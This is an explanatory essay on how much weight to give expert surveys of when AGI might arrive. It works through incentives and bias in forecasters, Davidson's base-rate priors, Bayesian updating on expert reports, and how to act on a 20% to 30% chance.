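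ESPAI's respondents come from many countries and from both universities and companies, but all of them work in AI, and fewer than one in ten is a woman. LEAP covers a wider range of professions because it includes economists and policy researchers.

A claim can be true even if the expert agreement behind it fails Miller's conditions. The experts may still have excellent reasons, but the fact that many people accept those reasons adds little evidence for the claim.

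### Who gains from an early date, and who from a late one?

Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study, and then supposes we learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The funding would explain the agreement at least as well as passive smoking being harmless would. Agreement inside AI companies has the same problem, since predicting an early date for AGI attracts investors and recruits.

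Some people have reasons to predict later dates. A founder developing an alternative to language models can raise money more easily if investors think language models are reaching their limits. Academics whose methods have gone out of fashion may hope to benefit from the same belief, and researchers who remember earlier failed predictions may fear looking foolish if they predict early dates.

Armstrong and Sotala describe a career incentive to give dates fifteen to twenty-five years away. A date that close makes the forecaster's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong until the forecaster's career is nearly over. This incentive could influence a fifty-year-old professor. It doesn't explain well why a doctoral student would give the same dates, since the student will still be working in 2046, and it can't explain why company heads name dates two or three years away.

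Funders could also bias forecasting projects. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias for a donor. Respondents receive $50 regardless of their answers.

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an incentive to make it, though the incentive doesn't show that the claim is false. Statements against the speaker's interest are much stronger evidence, and we can estimate the difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI company's chief executive would predict AGI by 2046 if it were coming by then, and an 80% chance if it were not. The prediction is then only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times as likely if AGI is coming by 2046 as if it is not, so someone who had given it a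 15% chance should move to less than 17%. If the same executive declined to make the prediction, the ratio would be 0.1/0.2, and the 15% should fall to about 8%.

Agreement between people with opposite interests is also more informative. Sam Altman and Yann LeCun gave similar timelines in 2024, but both worked for companies that were investing heavily in AI.

### What rough guesses can still show

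Grace lists experts' inconsistency first among ESPAI's limitations, and she doesn't claim that the survey's forecasts are reliable. She still gives two reasons to listen to AI researchers.

Even if every number in a survey is a guess, the survey can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, because that claim is about what researchers think. In 2023, only about one in ten respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median chance of 5% that AI would lead to extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group.

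The argument applies to dates as well. Half of the AI researchers asked about human-level AI (HLMI) in that format gave it at least a 30% chance within twenty years, so it is wrong to say that researchers dismiss the possibility. Researchers do consider the automation of every job (FAOL) in that time very unlikely, with a median answer of 2%.

Grace's second reason is that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government that speeds up or restricts a technology is guessing whether its benefits will outweigh its harms. She would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She also thinks experts' answers are often a better reason to study a problem urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

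Her argument doesn't show that experts' guesses are the best available. In the 2022 tournament, the typical expert's forecasts were less accurate than those of a simple rule that extended existing trends. An estimate made without expert opinion is therefore a useful starting point.

### A starting point from base rates

Nobody has built AGI, so it has no base rate in the ordinary sense. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated one by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

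The simplest approach treats every year as a trial that might have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*X*, and *n* years have since passed without success, the version of the model that Davidson favors gives the next year a chance of 1/(*X* + *n*). The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule, which Toby Ord used for decisive events, is the case where *X* is 2. After 64 years of failure to build AGI, it gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of success in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule assumes that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

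He chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 after considering other ambitious technologies that scientists had seriously tried to build, and inventions that had transformed work. With that figure, the chance by 2036 falls to 16/379, or 4%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, it is 9%.

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In two other versions, Davidson counted each 1% increase in researchers' total working time, or in the computing power used to build the largest systems, as a trial. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, and his central estimate rose to 8% using working time and 15% using computing power. He weighted the three versions equally and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

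| By the year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

A straight line between these dates gives about 10% by 2046 for the central estimate and 21% for the high one.

Decades of failure to build AGI are a weak reason for giving it a very low chance of arriving by 2036. In this model, someone who puts that chance below about 5% must have expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

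The first-year chance matters most and has the least evidence behind it. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, objected that AI research had no clear first trial, so a probability for it was meaningless. Davidson responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that the trials are a convenient way to describe how much effort AGI might take and need not be real. He says other methods would give similar results from the same assumptions. He admits those assumptions are highly subjective, and he intended the estimate to be updated with other evidence.

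### Updating on what experts report

Consider someone who gives AGI by 2046 a 15% chance before hearing any expert forecasts. This is between Davidson's central and high estimates, which seems reasonable because LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than his. The person then reads the expert surveys and judges that such reports would be three times likelier if AGI is coming by 2046 than if it is not. The calculation has three steps:

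- A 15% chance means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176.
- Multiplying by 3 gives odds of about 0.529.
- Converting back gives 0.529/1.529, or about 35%.

The chance stays at 15% if the ratio is 1, because the reports then carry no information, and rises to 64% if the ratio is 10.

| Chance before the reports | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 15% | 15% | 35% | 64% |
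| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% |

The experts' odds help show which ratio is sensible. LEAP's panel in effect gives AGI by 2046 a one-in-three chance. Moving from 15% to one in three takes a ratio of 2.8, so a person who chooses 3 adopts the panel's view almost completely. Someone who chooses 10 ends up at 64%, nearly twice the panel's estimate. As in Kahn's example, this makes sense only if the experts have largely separate reasons for their forecasts, but AI experts mostly work from the same evidence. Their recent tendency to underestimate AI progress could justify an estimate somewhat above the panel's, but hardly one as high as 64%.

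A person who doubts that anyone can date AGI should choose a ratio below 3. A ratio of 1.7 gives about 23%.

Counting correlated opinions as independent would produce absurd results. Suppose one expert's report is only 1.12 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2046 than if it isn't. Ten such reports, if independent, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.12¹⁰, or about 3. If all 2,778 of ESPAI's respondents were independent, the ratio would have 137 digits, and anyone who accepted it would have to be practically certain that AGI is coming by 2046.

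This calculation works only if the starting figure doesn't already include the evidence behind the experts' forecasts. Someone who arrived at 30% by following AI news has used much of the same information as the panel. Multiplying the odds by 3 would count that information twice, and the 56% in the table would be too high.

### "Most experts agree that the next two decades will be decisive"

Almost every part of this sentence goes beyond the evidence. "Most experts" doesn't specify which experts, and AI researchers, economists and company staff expect very different things. "Agree" is wrong for AGI dates, because answers differ widely even within one survey. "Will" presents odds of about one in three as a certainty.

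"Decisive" is the least supported part of the forecast, because neither LEAP nor ESPAI included a question about it. Their results can help us estimate when AGI might arrive, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its arrival would determine the long-run course of society.

A version that the evidence supports would be:

*Experts on a 2026 panel in effect gave a one-in-three chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every desk job by 2046. They disagreed widely, and nobody asked them whether those years would settle the long-run course of society.*

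A journalist who needs one short sentence could write that experts, on average, see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. That is still a striking forecast, and it reports the panel's answer to a question it was asked.

### Acting on a 20% or 30% chance

People regularly prepare for events they don't expect. Homeowners buy fire insurance although very few of them will ever have a serious fire. Whether to prepare depends on how much preparing helps if the event happens, compared with how much it wastes if it doesn't.

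Suppose an action brings a gain of *G* if AGI arrives by 2046 and a loss of *C* if it does not. The action is worthwhile on average when the chance of AGI by then is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*).

| Gain if AGI comes by 2046, compared with loss if it doesn't | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 9% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Equal | 50% |

A government might put a program to train a few hundred people to test advanced AI systems in the first row. The salaries are small compared with the harm that good testing could prevent, so the program is worth its cost whether the probability is 15%, 20% or 35%. For an action in the second row, the difference between 20% and 30% reverses the decision, so a better forecast would be worth paying for. Giving up saving for retirement in the belief that AGI will make everyone rich probably belongs below the last row, since poverty in old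 age would be much worse than having saved too much.

However likely AGI is to arrive soon, an action also has to work to be worth taking. A safety rule that prevents no harm wastes money, and a badly designed one could do damage.

Some actions are useful at almost any date:

| Action | If AGI arrives around 2030 | If it arrives after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how well AI does real jobs and who uses it | Gives early warning | Shows what is holding adoption back |
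| Write rules that apply once AI reaches a tested level of ability | The rules are ready in time | They cost companies little until then |
| Make unemployment insurance faster and broader | Helps if many people lose work at once | Helps in ordinary recessions |

The best balance of effort still depends on whether AGI arrives early or late. If it arrives in 2030, only work finished by then can help, whereas a late arrival would leave another twenty years to prepare. This is a reason to do urgent work first, even for someone who thinks an early date is unlikely.

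Expert agreement that the next two decades will be decisive for technology isn't a reason to abandon slow projects. A doctoral program in AI safety that opens in 2027 will produce its first graduates in the early 2030s, too late if AGI comes in 2030. But LEAP's experts in effect give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so on their figures the odds are better than four to one that those graduates will have time to use what they learned.
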